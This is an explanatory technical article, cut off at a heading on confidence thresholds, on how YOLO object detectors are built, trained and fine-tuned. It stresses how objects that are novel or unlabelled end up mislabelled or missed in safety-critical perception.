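# YOLO object detectors in safety-critical perception: training, fine-tuning and failures on novel objects

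## What a YOLO detector does and where safety depends on it

YOLO ("You Only Look Once") is a family of neural networks for object detection. Given a camera image, a YOLO network returns a list of rectangles, each with the name of a kind of object and a number between 0 and 1. Joseph Redmon, Santosh Divvala, Ross Girshick and Ali Farhadi introduced the first version in 2015. Earlier detectors such as R-CNN ran a network over thousands of candidate regions in every picture. YOLO processes the whole picture in a single pass, which gives it its name and makes it fast enough for live video from vehicles, robots, drones and surveillance cameras.

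The rectangle is the "box", the kind of object is the "class", and the number is the "class score". Whoever trains the network chooses the list of classes beforehand. The ready-made detectors from Ultralytics, the company that maintains several of the most popular versions, come with 80 classes from COCO, a public collection of labelled everyday photographs. The list includes person, car, bus, dog, horse and traffic light, but not deer, wheelchair or traffic cone.

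### From image to boxes

*Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes YOLO26, a convenient version to follow step by step. Its usual input is an image of 640 by 640 pixels, or about 1.2 million numbers at three colour values per pixel. A camera frame 1,920 pixels wide has to shrink to a third of its width first, so a distant pedestrian 45 pixels tall enters the network 15 pixels tall.

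The image first passes through the "backbone", a long stack of small filters that slide across the picture and respond to local patterns. Early layers respond to edges, and later ones to textures and parts of objects. The responses form a grid, which becomes coarser in later layers, while each cell carries more numbers about its patch of the image. The network uses three of these grids, with one cell for every 8, 16 and 32 pixels in each direction. The "neck" then mixes the three, so that the fine grid gains context from the coarse ones and the coarse grids gain detail.

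The "head" makes a prediction for every cell in the three grids, which have 80 × 80, 40 × 40 and 20 × 20 cells, or 8,400 in total. For each cell, it outputs four numbers for a box and one score for each class. With 80 classes, that is 84 numbers per cell and 705,600 per image, whether the image shows a crowded crossing or a blank wall.

A sigmoid function maps each class score to the range from 0 to 1 separately, so the scores at a location need not add up to one. A location on a van might have scores of 0.8 for "car" and 0.3 for "truck". On an empty stretch of road, all 80 scores should be close to zero, which is the only way the network can represent background. The scores are not calibrated probabilities, and nothing in the design guarantees that detections with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time.

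Older versions also output an "objectness" score, an estimate of whether a candidate box held any object at all. In YOLOv5, this was one of 85 numbers produced for each of 25,200 candidate boxes (three box templates at each of the 8,400 locations). YOLOv8 and later versions omit the score, as Ultralytics staff confirm in answer to a user's question. Objectness did not make YOLOv5 a detector of unfamiliar objects, because the model learned it from labelled examples of its own classes and the software multiplied it by the class score. But in the newer design, a high score for a listed class is the only sign that any object is present.

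Ordinary software then takes the highest class score at each location and discards the location if that score is below the confidence threshold. This step removes most of the 8,400 candidates. Ultralytics sets the threshold to 0.25 by default, but users can change it. A higher threshold removes false alarms but also some real objects to which the network gave low scores.

### Removing duplicate boxes

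A nearby car covers many grid cells, and several of them usually produce almost the same box. To remove the duplicates, the software measures how much two boxes overlap by their intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area they cover together.

Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted 20 pixels to the right of the other, share an area of 80 by 100 pixels, or 8,000 pixels. Together they cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000 pixels. Their IoU is 8,000/12,000, or about 0.67. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0.

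Non-maximum suppression (NMS) uses IoU in a loop. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a limit, and repeats with the next-highest-scoring box that remains. At the Ultralytics default limit of 0.5, NMS would delete the lower-scoring of the two boxes above. If the shift were 40 pixels, the IoU would be 6,000/14,000, or about 0.43, and NMS would keep both. NMS cannot distinguish a duplicate from a second object, so it can delete the box for one of two people who stand close together, one half hidden behind the other.

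NMS commonly runs only within each class. This is the default in software from the computer-vision company Roboflow, where a "person" box does not remove a "car" box however much the two overlap, according to Roboflow's *prediction parameters*. The pipeline can therefore output two boxes for one ambiguous object, each with a different class label.

Newer versions can run without NMS. YOLO26 has two heads on the same backbone and neck. The "one-to-many" head learns to predict each object from several locations, and NMS then removes the duplicates. The "one-to-one" head learns to predict each object from a single location, so it doesn't need NMS. It returns at most 300 detections per image, each with four coordinates, a score and a class.

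Which head runs depends on the software version. Jocher and colleagues present the one-to-one head as the default, but according to Ultralytics' *New Release* notes, a later update made the one-to-many head with NMS the default because it is slightly more accurate. Exporting the model to other hardware can also change how it runs. By default, Ultralytics exports the raw output and leaves NMS to whoever receives it. Jocher and colleagues mention that some hardware runtimes cannot execute the one-to-one head, in which case the export automatically falls back to the one-to-many head. These differences matter for a machine that somebody has tested for safety, because the same trained weights can yield different boxes after a software update or an export, and the test results apply only to the configuration tested.

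### The versions and who made them

Separate groups have released models under the YOLO name, so the version numbers do not trace a single line of descent. Redmon and Farhadi followed the original with YOLOv2 in 2016 and YOLOv3 in 2018. After that, Alexey Bochkovskiy and colleagues published YOLOv4 in 2020, the Chinese company Meituan made YOLOv6, and Tsinghua University produced YOLOv10, which introduced the NMS-free scheme. Sapkota and Karkee (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution*, separate these from the Ultralytics line: YOLOv5 (2020), YOLOv8 (2023), YOLO11 (2024) and YOLO26, which came out on 14 January 2026 according to Ultralytics' *YOLO26 vs YOLO11*. YOLOv5 made training and export easy enough for non-specialists, and YOLOv8 dropped the box templates. Sapkota and Karkee also list YOLO27 as a 2026 model, with preliminary scores and a transformer-based design for its larger sizes.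 At the end of November 2026, however, Ultralytics had not released its weights or set a launch date.

### How developers measure accuracy

To score a detector, developers run it on images in which people have drawn the correct boxes. A detection counts as correct if it has the right class and its IoU with a drawn box reaches a minimum, often 0.5. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of drawn boxes that the detector found. Suppose a set of images contains ten labelled pedestrians, and the detector makes eight detections, six of them correct. Precision is 6/8, or 75%, and recall is 6/10, or 60%.

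Precision and recall both depend on the confidence threshold. Lowering it usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision summarizes this trade-off for one class as the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold falls from high to low. The mean over all classes is mean average precision (mAP). The COCO version also averages over ten IoU minimums, from 0.50 to 0.95, so loosely drawn boxes lower the score. A score of 57.5 therefore does not mean that the detector finds 57.5% of objects.

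Ultralytics gives these figures for the five sizes of YOLO26, with speed in milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor and on an NVIDIA T4, a graphics card for servers:

| Model | mAP with NMS | mAP without NMS | Processor (ms) | T4 (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26n | 40.9 | 40.1 | 38.9 | 1.7 |
| YOLO26s | 48.6 | 47.8 | 87.2 | 2.5 |
| YOLO26m | 53.1 | 52.5 | 220.0 | 4.7 |
| YOLO26l | 55.0 | 54.4 | 286.2 | 6.2 |
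| YOLO26x | 57.5 | 56.9 | 525.8 | 11.8 |

The speeds are for the NMS-free head. In their abstract, Jocher and colleagues report them alongside the slightly higher accuracy of the other head, so no single configuration achieves both headline figures. The accuracy gap between the heads is under one point of mAP, which is small compared with the difference between model sizes.

A bigger limitation for safety is that mAP covers only the classes on the list. COCO photographs contain plenty of objects that are not on the list. If the detector reports one of them as a "dog", its precision for dogs falls, but if it reports nothing, the score does not change, because the object has no labelled box. A detector could miss every off-list object in the test set and still have an excellent mAP. The measure also averages over all confidence thresholds, whereas a deployed system runs at one.

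### An object that is not on the list

Researchers studying this problem distinguish known classes, which are on the training list, from novel objects, which belong to none of those classes. A deer is a novel object for a detector trained on the 80 COCO classes.

The backbone responds to the deer's legs, fur and outline much as it would to any animal's. The head then computes 80 class scores at each location, but none is for "deer" or "something else". In an invented example, the best location scores 0.41 for "horse", 0.12 for "dog" and less than 0.05 for every other class, so the detector reports a horse. A few frames later, the light is worse and the horse score drops to 0.19, which is below the threshold, so the detector reports nothing.

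These are the only two possibilities. Either some known class scores above the threshold and the deer comes out under a wrong name, or none does and the deer leaves no trace in the output. The first is a hallucinated detection, a term that also covers boxes on empty background. The second is a missed novel object. Moving the threshold converts some cases of one into the other. It cannot produce a correct answer, because the output has no place for one. (Ultralytics also offers YOLOE-26, a variant without this fixed list: at run time the user names the classes in text or shows example images, or else leaves the detector to draw on a built-in vocabulary.)

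When a detector mislabels a novel object, it still outputs a box, so a car that brakes for horses will also brake for a deer labelled "horse". Mislabelling causes harm when the car's response depends on the label, for instance when the detector labels a drifting plastic bag as a person and the car brakes hard with a lorry behind it. If the detector misses the object entirely, its output is the same as for an empty road, so the rest of the system has nothing to correct.

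### Where safety depends on the boxes

A function is safety-critical if its failure can injure or kill someone, so whether a detector is safety-critical depends on how it is used. Ultralytics offers ready-made applications that use its detectors to manage queues and monitor workouts, where missing a person makes a statistic wrong. Missing a person can injure or kill them if an emergency brake relies on the same detector's bounding boxes, or if a robot arm relies on them to stop when a worker comes near.

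Safety depends more on the detector when fewer other sensors cover the same scene. A lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, may register a solid obstacle that the camera detector missed if it covers the same area. A small drone with one camera may have no other way to detect that obstacle.

Speed also matters, because a car at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres per second. On the ordinary processor in the table, YOLO26x takes 526 milliseconds to process an image, during which the car travels almost 15 metres, compared with about one metre for YOLO26n. Designers with limited hardware have a good reason to pick the small models, which are also the least accurate.

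It is harder to establish where YOLO detectors carry this kind of responsibility today. In a March press release, Ultralytics (2026) claimed that its models were used 2.5 billion times a day, in factories, logistics, healthcare systems and autonomous vehicles. By December, Ultralytics (2026) had raised the figure to 4.6 billion. Both figures are the company's own, and it named no specific vehicle or hospital in the March release. "Used in autonomous vehicles" could mean that the braking system relies on the detector's boxes, or only that the boxes help engineers sort recorded video.

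Open-source projects are easier to check because anyone can read the code and trace which components use the detector's bounding boxes. Autoware, a free software stack for self-driving vehicles, has included a camera detector built on YOLOX, a YOLO variant that the Chinese company Megvii published in 2021. Autoware also detects obstacles by lidar, so the vehicle may still respond to an object that the camera detector misses.

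Many makers of commercial driving systems do not disclose which detector they use, and it may have little in common with YOLO. An accident in which such a car fails to respond to an unusual object shows that the hazard is real for camera-based driving, but it does not measure how YOLO performs.

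## How a YOLO detector is trained

Training sets the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside its filters. The smallest YOLO26 model has 2.4 million weights and the largest has 55.7 million. The weights start out random, so an untrained network produces meaningless boxes and scores. The training software runs a batch of labelled images through the network, measures how far the output is from the labels, and changes every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this step many thousands of times.

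Ultralytics' *YOLO26 Training Recipe* lists the settings used to train the released models. Every size first trained for 150 epochs (passes through all the training images) on Objects365, a public image collection with 365 labelled classes, and then on COCO, which has 80 classes. COCO has about 118,000 training images and each step used 128, so one epoch took about 920 steps. YOLO26s trained on COCO for 70 epochs, or roughly 65,000 steps. The smallest model trained on it for 245 epochs and the largest for 40.

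### Altering the images

Before an image enters the network, the software randomly alters it, a step called augmentation. The most distinctive method, mosaic, joins four training images into one. Objects then appear smaller, in unusual positions and next to things they are rarely near. The software adjusts the labelled boxes to match.

In the COCO stage, Ultralytics applied mosaic with a probability of 91% for the smallest model and 99% for the others. It switched mosaic off for the last ten epochs, so training ended on ordinary photographs. The software also flips images left to right, resizes and shifts them, and changes their colours and brightness. "Mixup" overlays two images as if both were half transparent, and "copy-paste" inserts labelled objects from one image into another. Larger models get stronger augmentation because they have more capacity to memorize the training set. For example,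 the probability of mixup is 43% for the three largest sizes and 1% for the smallest.

Errors at this stage corrupt the labels, so Ultralytics advises users to check that the boxes still cover their objects after rotation and scaling. Its software saves pictures of the first three batches of every run for this check.

Augmentation varies the size, position and colour of the objects in the training set, but it adds no new kinds of object. If a traffic cone in a street photograph has no label, the cone remains unlabelled in every altered copy that still shows it.

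### Matching labels to locations

The altered images pass through the network, which makes a prediction at each of its 8,400 locations. An image may have only five or ten labeled boxes, so a step called label assignment determines which locations should have predicted each box.

YOLO26 uses a method called task-aligned assignment. A location is a candidate for a labelled object only if its centre lies inside the object's box. The software then ranks the candidates by a score t:

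t = s^α × u^β

Here s is the class score that the location currently gives to the object's true class, and u is the IoU between the location's predicted box and the labelled box. In the loss code that Ultralytics publishes, α is 0.5 and β is 6. (The code uses a variant of IoU that also falls when a box is off-centre or has the wrong proportions. The example below uses plain IoU.)

Suppose that two locations are candidates for the same labelled person. Location A is fairly sure of the class but its box fits poorly. Location B has a low class score and a better box:

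| | Class score s | IoU u | s^0.5 | u^6 | t | Target for "person" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.894 | 0.047 | 0.042 | 0.23 |
| Location B | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.548 | 0.262 | 0.144 | 0.80 |

B's t is more than three times as high. The large exponent on IoU makes t much more sensitive to the fit of the box than to the class score. A drop in IoU from 0.8 to 0.6 cuts t by more than 80%, while halving the class score cuts it by only 29%.

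The last column shows the target, the value towards which training moves each location's "person" score. In the Ultralytics assignment code, the location with the highest t gets a target equal to the best IoU among the object's assigned locations, here 0.80, rather than 1. The other targets are scaled down in proportion to t, so A gets 0.80 × 0.042/0.144, or 0.23. A class score therefore reflects both how likely the class is and how well the box fits, which is one more reason not to read it as a probability.

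The target is zero for the other 79 classes at both locations, and for all 80 classes at every location without an assigned object. If two objects match the same location, it is assigned to the one with the higher IoU. The ranking depends on the network's current predictions, so the assignments change during training.

### The two heads

According to Jocher and colleagues, YOLO26's one-to-many head assigns each object the ten candidate locations with the highest t. Its one-to-one head takes the top seven and then keeps only the best one.

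In an image with seven labelled objects, the one-to-many head thus assigns at most 70 of its 8,400 locations (0.8%) to objects, and the one-to-one head assigns seven. Both heads treat all other locations as background. For the one-to-one head, these include location A in the table, which is on a person but has a "person" target of zero because location B was assigned to that person instead. Many such cases train the head to give a high score at only one location per object.

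Jocher and colleagues train both heads, regardless of which one the user later runs. The one-to-many head provides more examples per image and is easier to train early on. The shared backbone benefits from both.

The released models do not match this description exactly. Their stored settings contain a single "top-k" value for label assignment (8 for the smallest model and 5 for the others), with no indication of which head it applies to. Ultralytics made these models with an experimental version of its code and expects retraining with the public version to produce very similar accuracy but not identical weights. Similar accuracy is a weak guarantee for a safety case, because two models with the same mAP can still give different results for a particular object.

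### Very small objects

The rule that a location's centre must lie inside the labelled box can leave a tiny object with no candidates. On the finest grid, the centres are 8 pixels apart, so a distant pedestrian who is 15 pixels tall and 5 pixels wide in the shrunken image can fall between two columns of centres.

Such an object arguably harms training, although Jocher and colleagues describe it as contributing nothing. The class loss covers every location, so the cells on and around the pedestrian still get a target of zero for "person", and the detector is trained to treat a correctly labelled pedestrian as background.

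Their remedy is "small-target-aware label assignment", or STAL. If a side of a labelled box is shorter than 8 pixels, the software treats it as 16 pixels long when selecting candidates. Here, the 5-pixel width becomes 16 pixels, which is wide enough to cover at least one column of centres. The software still uses the original box to compute the IoU and train the coordinates, so the network does not learn to draw oversized boxes. The current public code goes slightly further than the paper and enlarges every side shorter than 16 pixels.

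In a test on the older YOLO11s, STAL had a modest benefit, raising mAP from 46.6 to 46.8 and accuracy on small objects from 29.0 to 29.6. The benefit depended on the size of the enlargement. With 8 pixels instead of 16, accuracy on small objects fell to 27.7, and with 32 pixels it fell to 28.3, both below the result without STAL.

### From errors to a single number

The loss is a single number that sums up how wrong the output is. Its classification part treats each class score as the answer to a separate yes-or-no question and applies binary cross-entropy:

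cost = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

where p is the score and y the target. When the target is 1, the cost is −ln p: a score of 0.8 costs 0.22 and a score of 0.1 costs 2.30. When the target is 0, the cost is −ln(1 − p), so the same two scores cost 1.61 and 0.11.

The derivative of this loss with respect to the sigmoid's input is p − y, the predicted score minus the target. It determines how strongly training pushes the score up or down. At location B, it is 0.30 − 0.80 = −0.50, so training raises the "person" score. At location A, it is 0.80 − 0.23 = 0.57, so training lowers the score even though a person is there.

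The software adds up this loss over all classes and locations, then divides it by the sum of the targets. With 8,400 locations and 80 classes, each head produces 672,000 class scores per image. In the image with seven objects, at most 70 of these scores have a target above zero. An image without labels is also valid for training, and all its targets are zero.

The box part of the loss covers only the assigned locations. It is the sum of a penalty for low IoU and the average distance between the predicted and true edges. A background location has no correct box, so training does not correct the four coordinates predicted there.

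The edge-distance penalty is new in YOLO26. It replaces Distribution Focal Loss (DFL), which Ultralytics had used since YOLOv8. With DFL, the network output 16 numbers, rather than one, for the distance from a location to each edge of the box. The software converted these numbers into probabilities for distances of 0 to 15 grid cells, then took the average distance, weighted by probability. If half the probability was on 6 cells and half on 7, the distance was 6.5 cells, or 208 pixels on the coarsest grid.

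DFL needed 64 numbers per box instead of four. It also limited box size, because no edge could be more than 15 cells from the location. On the coarsest grid, 15 cells is 480 pixels, so a box could be at most 960 pixels wide. The limit rarely matters in a 640-pixel image, but in a 1,280-pixel image the box can be too small for a large object, which on a vehicle's camera is often a close one.

Jocher and colleagues trained YOLO26s with and without distribution focal loss (DFL). At 640 pixels, removing DFL raised mAP by 0.3 points and accuracy on large objects by 1.0 point. At 1,280 pixels, it raised them by 1.3 and 2.2 points, but accuracy on medium-sized objects fell from 55.7 to 55.2.

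### Combining the heads and updating the weights

Each head has its own loss. YOLOv10 gave both losses equal weight throughout training. YOLO26 shifts the weight gradually from the one-to-many head to the one-to-one head, a scheme that Jocher and colleagues call Progressive Loss:

total loss = α(t) × one-to-many loss + (1 − α(t)) × one-to-one loss

In this formula, t is the number of the epoch, counted from zero, and α is a weight unrelated to the exponent above. It falls in a straight line from 0.8 to 0.1 over E epochs:

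α(t) = 0.8 − 0.7 × t/(E − 1)

In a run of 71 epochs, α is 0.8 at the start, 0.45 halfway through and 0.1 in the last epoch. Training therefore relies at first on the head with more examples and later concentrates on the head that runs without NMS.

The software then computes the gradient for each weight in the network, which is the rate at which the total loss changes as that weight changes. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method, moves each weight a small step against the average of its current and recent gradients.

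Jocher and colleagues train YOLO26 with MuSGD, which combines SGD with Muon, a method from the training of large language models. A layer's weights form a matrix, and an ordinary update may change it strongly in a few directions and hardly at all in the rest. Muon rescales the update so that all directions change by a similar amount. For most model sizes, the recipe scales the Muon update by 0.436 and the SGD update by 0.479. MuSGD uses only SGD for single-column parameters, such as the constant that a layer adds to its output.

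Trained from scratch on COCO, a YOLO26 model reached 47.4 mAP in 500 epochs with MuSGD, compared with 47.0 in 600 epochs with SGD.

### What each change contributed

Jocher and colleagues also started from YOLO11s and added the changes one at a time until they arrived at YOLO26s. Each row in this table includes all the rows above it:

| Step | mAP with NMS | mAP without NMS |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 47.0 | – |
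| Remove DFL | 46.4 | – |
| Add edge-distance penalty | 46.6 | – |
| Add STAL | 46.8 | – |
| Refine backbone and neck | 47.0 | – |
| Add one-to-one head | 47.0 | 46.4 |
| Add Progressive Loss | 47.2 | 46.7 |
| Add MuSGD | 47.6 | 47.1 |
| Pretrain on Objects365 | 48.0 | 47.4 |
| Search for better settings | 48.6 | 47.8 |

More training data and an automated search for better settings, shown in the last two rows, account for 1.0 of the 1.6 points gained. The new methods that the paper focuses on account for the rest. Removing DFL first lowered the score by 0.6 points, which the next three changes recovered, so the main benefit of removing it at this image size is a smaller and faster network.

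These are the developer's own results. The table gives one figure per step and no spread over repeated runs, so some of the 0.2-point differences may be due to chance. The same caution applies to Progressive Loss, since the six weight schedules the company compared all scored between 46.3 and 46.7, and the chosen one beat constant equal weights by 0.3 points.

Every number in the table is also an mAP, so none of these experiments measured how the training changes affected the detector's performance on objects outside the list.

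### The older objectness score

Until YOLOv5, the network learned about background through the objectness score, which the software multiplied by each class score. A "person" score of 0.9 with an objectness of 0.05 gave a final score of 0.045, well below any usual threshold.

In YOLOv3, the objectness target was 1 for the box template that best fitted a labelled object and 0 for nearly all others. The loss excluded templates that overlapped an object well but were not the best fit. YOLOv5 replaced the target of 1 with the predicted box's IoU with the labelled object. Both versions computed the class loss only at locations assigned to an object, so training did not penalise a "person" score of 0.9 on a blank wall. A low objectness score would cancel it.

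When YOLOv8 dropped objectness, the class scores also had to indicate whether an object was present. Every class score now has a target at every location, and that target is almost always zero. If a training image contains an unlabelled horse, training YOLOv5 pushes down one objectness score, which lowers the final scores for all classes together. Training YOLOv8 and its successors pushes down each class score separately, and pushes hardest on the highest scores. Both designs are therefore trained to report no object where the horse is.

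### Unlabelled objects become background

In training, a location without an assigned object has a target of zero for every class, whatever the pixels show. The software sets these targets from the label file alone, so it treats a patch of road with an unlabelled cone on it the same as an empty patch.

Training images also contain many unlabelled objects. Some belong to a listed class but were overlooked by the annotators. Many more belong to no listed class, so even perfect annotation would leave them out. LVIS, a later dataset that relabels COCO photographs, has more than 1,200 categories, compared with COCO's 80.

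Jocher and colleagues found that the original annotations in the training data for YOLOE-26, their open-vocabulary model, left out "a substantial number of objects" that a trained model could detect reliably. They therefore ran such a model over the images with a vocabulary of 4,585 classes. They added each detection as a new label if it scored above 0.5 and did not overlap much with an existing box, then trained again.

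On LVIS, this raised accuracy from 29.7 to 31.0 with NMS and from 28.8 to 29.9 without it. This was the largest improvement in the final stages of Jocher and colleagues' comparison, and they attribute it to better and more varied labels. The result is consistent with missing labels doing harm, but the experiment does not isolate that effect, because the new boxes also gave the model more positive examples to learn from. The images were also not COCO photographs, and the model was not a standard YOLO detector with a fixed list of classes.

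Training teaches the network to treat unlabelled objects as background. For example, a training photograph for a detector of people, cars and bicycles might contain a horse. Because the horse has no label, the target score for "person" at any location on it is zero. If the network currently gives one of those locations a "person" score of 0.8, the loss is −ln(1 − 0.8) = 1.61, and the update lowers the score. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit (the raw score before the sigmoid) is 0.8 there, 80 times larger than on a patch of grass with a "person" score of 0.01. Per location, training therefore acts most strongly against the unlabelled objects that the network most readily confuses with a known class.

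If the training images contain enough unlabelled horses, the detector stops reporting horses as persons. That is enough if the only aim is to avoid false reports of people. But the detector has learned to output nothing for a horse, even though a horse on the road is a real obstacle. This training reduces hallucinated detections by turning them into missed novel objects.

The training of the released YOLO26 models shows that what counts as background depends on the label list rather than the image. The first stage uses Objects365, whose 365 classes include traffic cones, so the network learns to detect them. The second stage uses COCO, which has no traffic cone class. A cone in a COCO street photograph is therefore background, and any score it gets for a listed class counts as an error. The backbone may well keep filters that respond to cones, but none of the 80 class scores is for cones.

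The argument has exceptions. An unlabelled object can lie inside the box of a labelled one, as a helmet does on a cyclist. Locations on the helmet are then candidates for "person", and the network may learn the helmet as part of what a person looks like. The effect of a missing label also depends on whether other objects of the same kind are labelled. If annotators labelled 95 of 100 dogs, the other five push the "dog" score down, but the 95 push it up far more often. This may explain how the model in the YOLOE-26 experiment could detect objects that the annotators had missed. A kind of object that is not on the list has no positive examples to outweigh the push towards background.

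### Objects that never appear in training

The argument about unlabelled objects applies only to objects that appear in the training images. If no training image contains an overturned trailer, no term in the loss depends on what the network outputs for one, so training teaches it neither to report the trailer nor to ignore it. Its response will depend on what it learned from other content in the training images.

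A toy model shows what can happen. Suppose that the "person" score depends on just two features, an upright outline and a pair of legs, each measured from 0 to 1:

score = sigmoid(−6 + 5 × outline + 4 × legs)

The −6 arises because nearly all locations in training are background. Without either feature, the score is 0.002. A person with both features at 1 scores 0.95.

Suppose the detector now encounters two objects that were in no training image. A mattress lying in the lane has an outline value of 0.1 and a legs value of 0, so it scores 0.004 and the detector reports nothing. A shop mannequin at the kerb has an outline value of 0.9 and a legs value of 0.5, because a coat covers part of its legs. It scores 0.62, and the detector reports a person. Training did not aim for either outcome. A real network has far more features, most of them unnamed, but it also computes its class scores from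 features that helped distinguish the listed classes from each other and from the background in the training images.

The toy model suggests that an object with few features of any known class will tend to score near the low default, so the detector will ignore it. An object with many features of a known class will tend to be labeled as that class. But the outcome is hard to predict from appearance alone, because nobody chose the features and people may not notice the ones that matter.

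If unlabelled mannequins were added to the training images, the loss would penalize the network for detecting them as people. Lowering the weight of the outline from 5 to 4 reduces the mannequin's score from 0.62 to 0.40, but it also reduces the real person's score from 0.95 to 0.88. To separate the two without lowering the person's score, the network has to learn another feature that differs between them, such as movement, which a single image does not contain, or skin texture, which may be invisible at a distance.

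A developer watching the training run will not see any of this. The training and validation images usually come from the same collection, so objects missing from the first set are often missing from the second. If overturned trailers are missing from both, the loss and the mAP would be the same whether the detector ignores them, calls them buses, or does either depending on the light.

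## Fine-tuning a YOLO detector for a new task

Few people who need a detector for a specialized task train it from random weights. According to Jocher and colleagues, a YOLO model trained with standard methods needs roughly 600 epochs to reach competitive accuracy on COCO, and most users have neither the computing time nor 118,000 labelled images. Instead, they fine-tune a model that already detects the 80 COCO classes, which means downloading its weights and continuing to train it on a much smaller dataset of their own.

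A hypothetical railway company wants a camera on the front of a slow track machine to detect people and excavators in its path. It has 2,000 labelled training images for two classes, "worker" and "excavator". COCO has a class for people but none for excavators. An airport looking for bolts and dropped tools on a runway would follow the same procedure but have almost no relevant COCO classes to build on.

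### Replacing the output layer

The software builds a network with two classes instead of 80 and copies into it every pretrained weight that still fits. Only the last layer of the class branch depends on the number of classes, because it produces one score per class at each location, so the backbone, the neck and the layers that predict boxes all receive their pretrained weights. According to Ultralytics' *How to Fine-Tune YOLO on a Custom Dataset*, 696 of YOLO26n's 708 weight arrays carry over when the number of classes changes from 80 to five. The other 12 are the weights and constants of that last layer, which has six copies, one per grid in each of the two heads.

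The new layer starts from random numbers, except where a class name on the new list matches one on the old list. For a matching class, the software copies the learned bias, and also the weights if the layer's width has not changed. COCO has no "worker" class, so the railway company's most important class starts from random numbers at this layer. Naming it "person" would have preserved at least the learned bias. The name also influences what annotators draw boxes around. If the class is called "worker", they may skip a passenger who has climbed down onto the track, and training then treats passengers as background.

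With two classes, the detector outputs six numbers at each location instead of 84, which reduces the total per image from 705,600 to 50,400. It stops outputting scores for cows, cars and suitcases before training begins.

### Learning rate and frozen layers

In the first training steps, the randomly initialized layer makes large errors, and the resulting gradients can damage useful filters in the backbone and neck. Developers usually limit this by keeping early weight updates small. A warm-up does this by raising the learning rate, which scales every update, linearly from zero to its planned value. Developers can also freeze layers so that training doesn't change their weights.

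The table gives the current defaults in the Ultralytics software, next to the values that Ultralytics suggests for datasets of fewer than 1,000 images:

| Setting | Default | Under 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 100 | 50 |
| Epochs without improvement before stopping | 100 | 20 |
| Images per batch | 16 | – |
| Image size | 640 pixels | – |
| Warm-up | 3 epochs | – |
| Frozen layers | none | first 10 |
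| Optimizer | automatic | AdamW |
| Learning rate | automatic | 0.001 |
| Mosaic probability | 100% | 50% |

A default run never stops early, because the waiting period (the number of epochs without improvement before training stops) is as long as the whole run. For fine-tuning, Ultralytics advises a wait of 10 to 20 epochs. Its search for YOLO26's settings chose about one epoch of warm-up. Ultralytics' *Machine Learning Best Practices and Tips for Model Training* gives 300 epochs of training as a good starting point, but the examples in the fine-tuning guide use 50.

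The automatic setting depends on the planned number of weight updates. The software makes one update per 64 images (four batches of 16), so 2,000 images give 32 updates per epoch and 3,200 in 100 epochs. For runs of up to 10,000 updates, it uses AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight separately, with a learning rate of 0.01/(4 + number of classes). The rate for two classes is 0.0017, about 14 times the 0.00012 for 80 classes, so the pretrained layers can change more when there are fewer classes. A user who wants a lower rate to protect those layers must also name an optimizer, because the automatic setting ignores any rate the user enters.

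How many layers to freeze depends on how much the new objects differ from the old ones. In its guide to freezing layers in YOLOv5, Ultralytics fine-tuned YOLOv5m from COCO weights on Pascal VOC, a 20-class image dataset. Freezing either the backbone or everything except the final output layers sped up training and saved memory but slightly lowered mAP. This was an easy test, because all 20 classes are also in COCO under the same or similar names.

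Gandhi and Gandhi (2025) fine-tuned YOLOv8n on a harder task, telling six kinds of fruit apart. When they trained only the head, mAP at an IoU of 0.5 was 67.5. It rose to 75.2 when they also trained part of the neck, and to 77.3 when they trained the whole neck. They tested one small model on one dataset, so the best number of layers to freeze may be different for detecting rail workers. Ultralytics suggests trying several freezing depths and comparing the validation mAP.

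For images that look nothing like COCO photographs, such as microscope or aerial pictures, Ultralytics recommends either freezing no layers or training in two stages. In its example, the first 10 layers stay frozen for 20 epochs while the new output layer stabilizes, then the whole network trains for another 30 epochs at a low learning rate.

### Collecting and splitting the images

Ultralytics' *Tips for Best YOLOv5 Training Results* recommends at least 1,500 images and 10,000 labelled objects per class, with images from different seasons, weather, lighting and cameras. For fine-tuning, Ultralytics told a user that 50 to 200 images per class can already give a useful signal, and that 500 to 2,000 or more make the result robust. The railway company has about 1,000 images per class, which meets the guideline for robust fine-tuning but not the 1,500-image recommendation.

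The company also needs two sets of images that it does not train on: a validation set and a test set. The software uses the validation set to choose which epoch's weights to keep, so the score on that set is slightly too high. The final check needs the test set, which must have played no part in any decision. Ultralytics advises keeping the split fixed between training runs and changing one thing at a time, so that the company can tell what changed the score.

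Splitting video frames at random between training and validation can inflate the validation score. Suppose the company took its images from 30 clips, at two frames per second. A random split can put one frame in training and the next, half a second later, in validation, with the same worker in the same pose in front of the same hedge. A network that had merely memorized the training frames would then score well. Ultralytics advises keeping groups of near-duplicates within one part of the split. For a safety claim, it is better to keep whole scenes together, so that every clip from one site on one day is in the same part. The validation score then tends to be lower, but it is closer to what the detector will achieve at a new site.

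Two software settings can undermine this care. The option to train on a fraction of the images takes the first ones by file path, not a random sample. If the paths begin with the site name, a trial run on 10% of the data may cover only one site. By default, the software validates the head that uses NMS. If the track machine will run the NMS-free head, the developer has to change that setting, or the software will choose the weights based on the other head's performance.

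### Images without objects

To reduce false alarms, Ultralytics recommends that up to 10% of the training images contain none of the objects to be detected. For comparison, it says COCO has about 1,000 such images, or 1% of the total. The advice dates from YOLOv5, and Ultralytics gives no measurements to support the 10% figure. For the railway company, that limit would mean at most 200 photographs of empty track, signal boxes and hedges.

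These images need no labels. Every location in them has a target of zero for both classes, so they work best against false alarms on the things they show. Photographs of bare track will do little to stop the detector from reporting a row of orange marker posts as workers. A reply in *YOLO v8 consider the background as a target*, a thread on the Ultralytics forum, recommends collecting images from the scenes where the false alarms occur, with backgrounds that resemble the target objects. Proximal negatives are a more deliberate form of this remedy.

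Training treats every unlabelled object as background, even one that matters, such as a cow on the track in an "empty" image. The software also treats an image with a missing label file as empty, so fifty photographs of workers with lost label files would train the detector to ignore workers. It reports missing label files when it scans the dataset, but someone has to read that report.

### Choosing the confidence threshold

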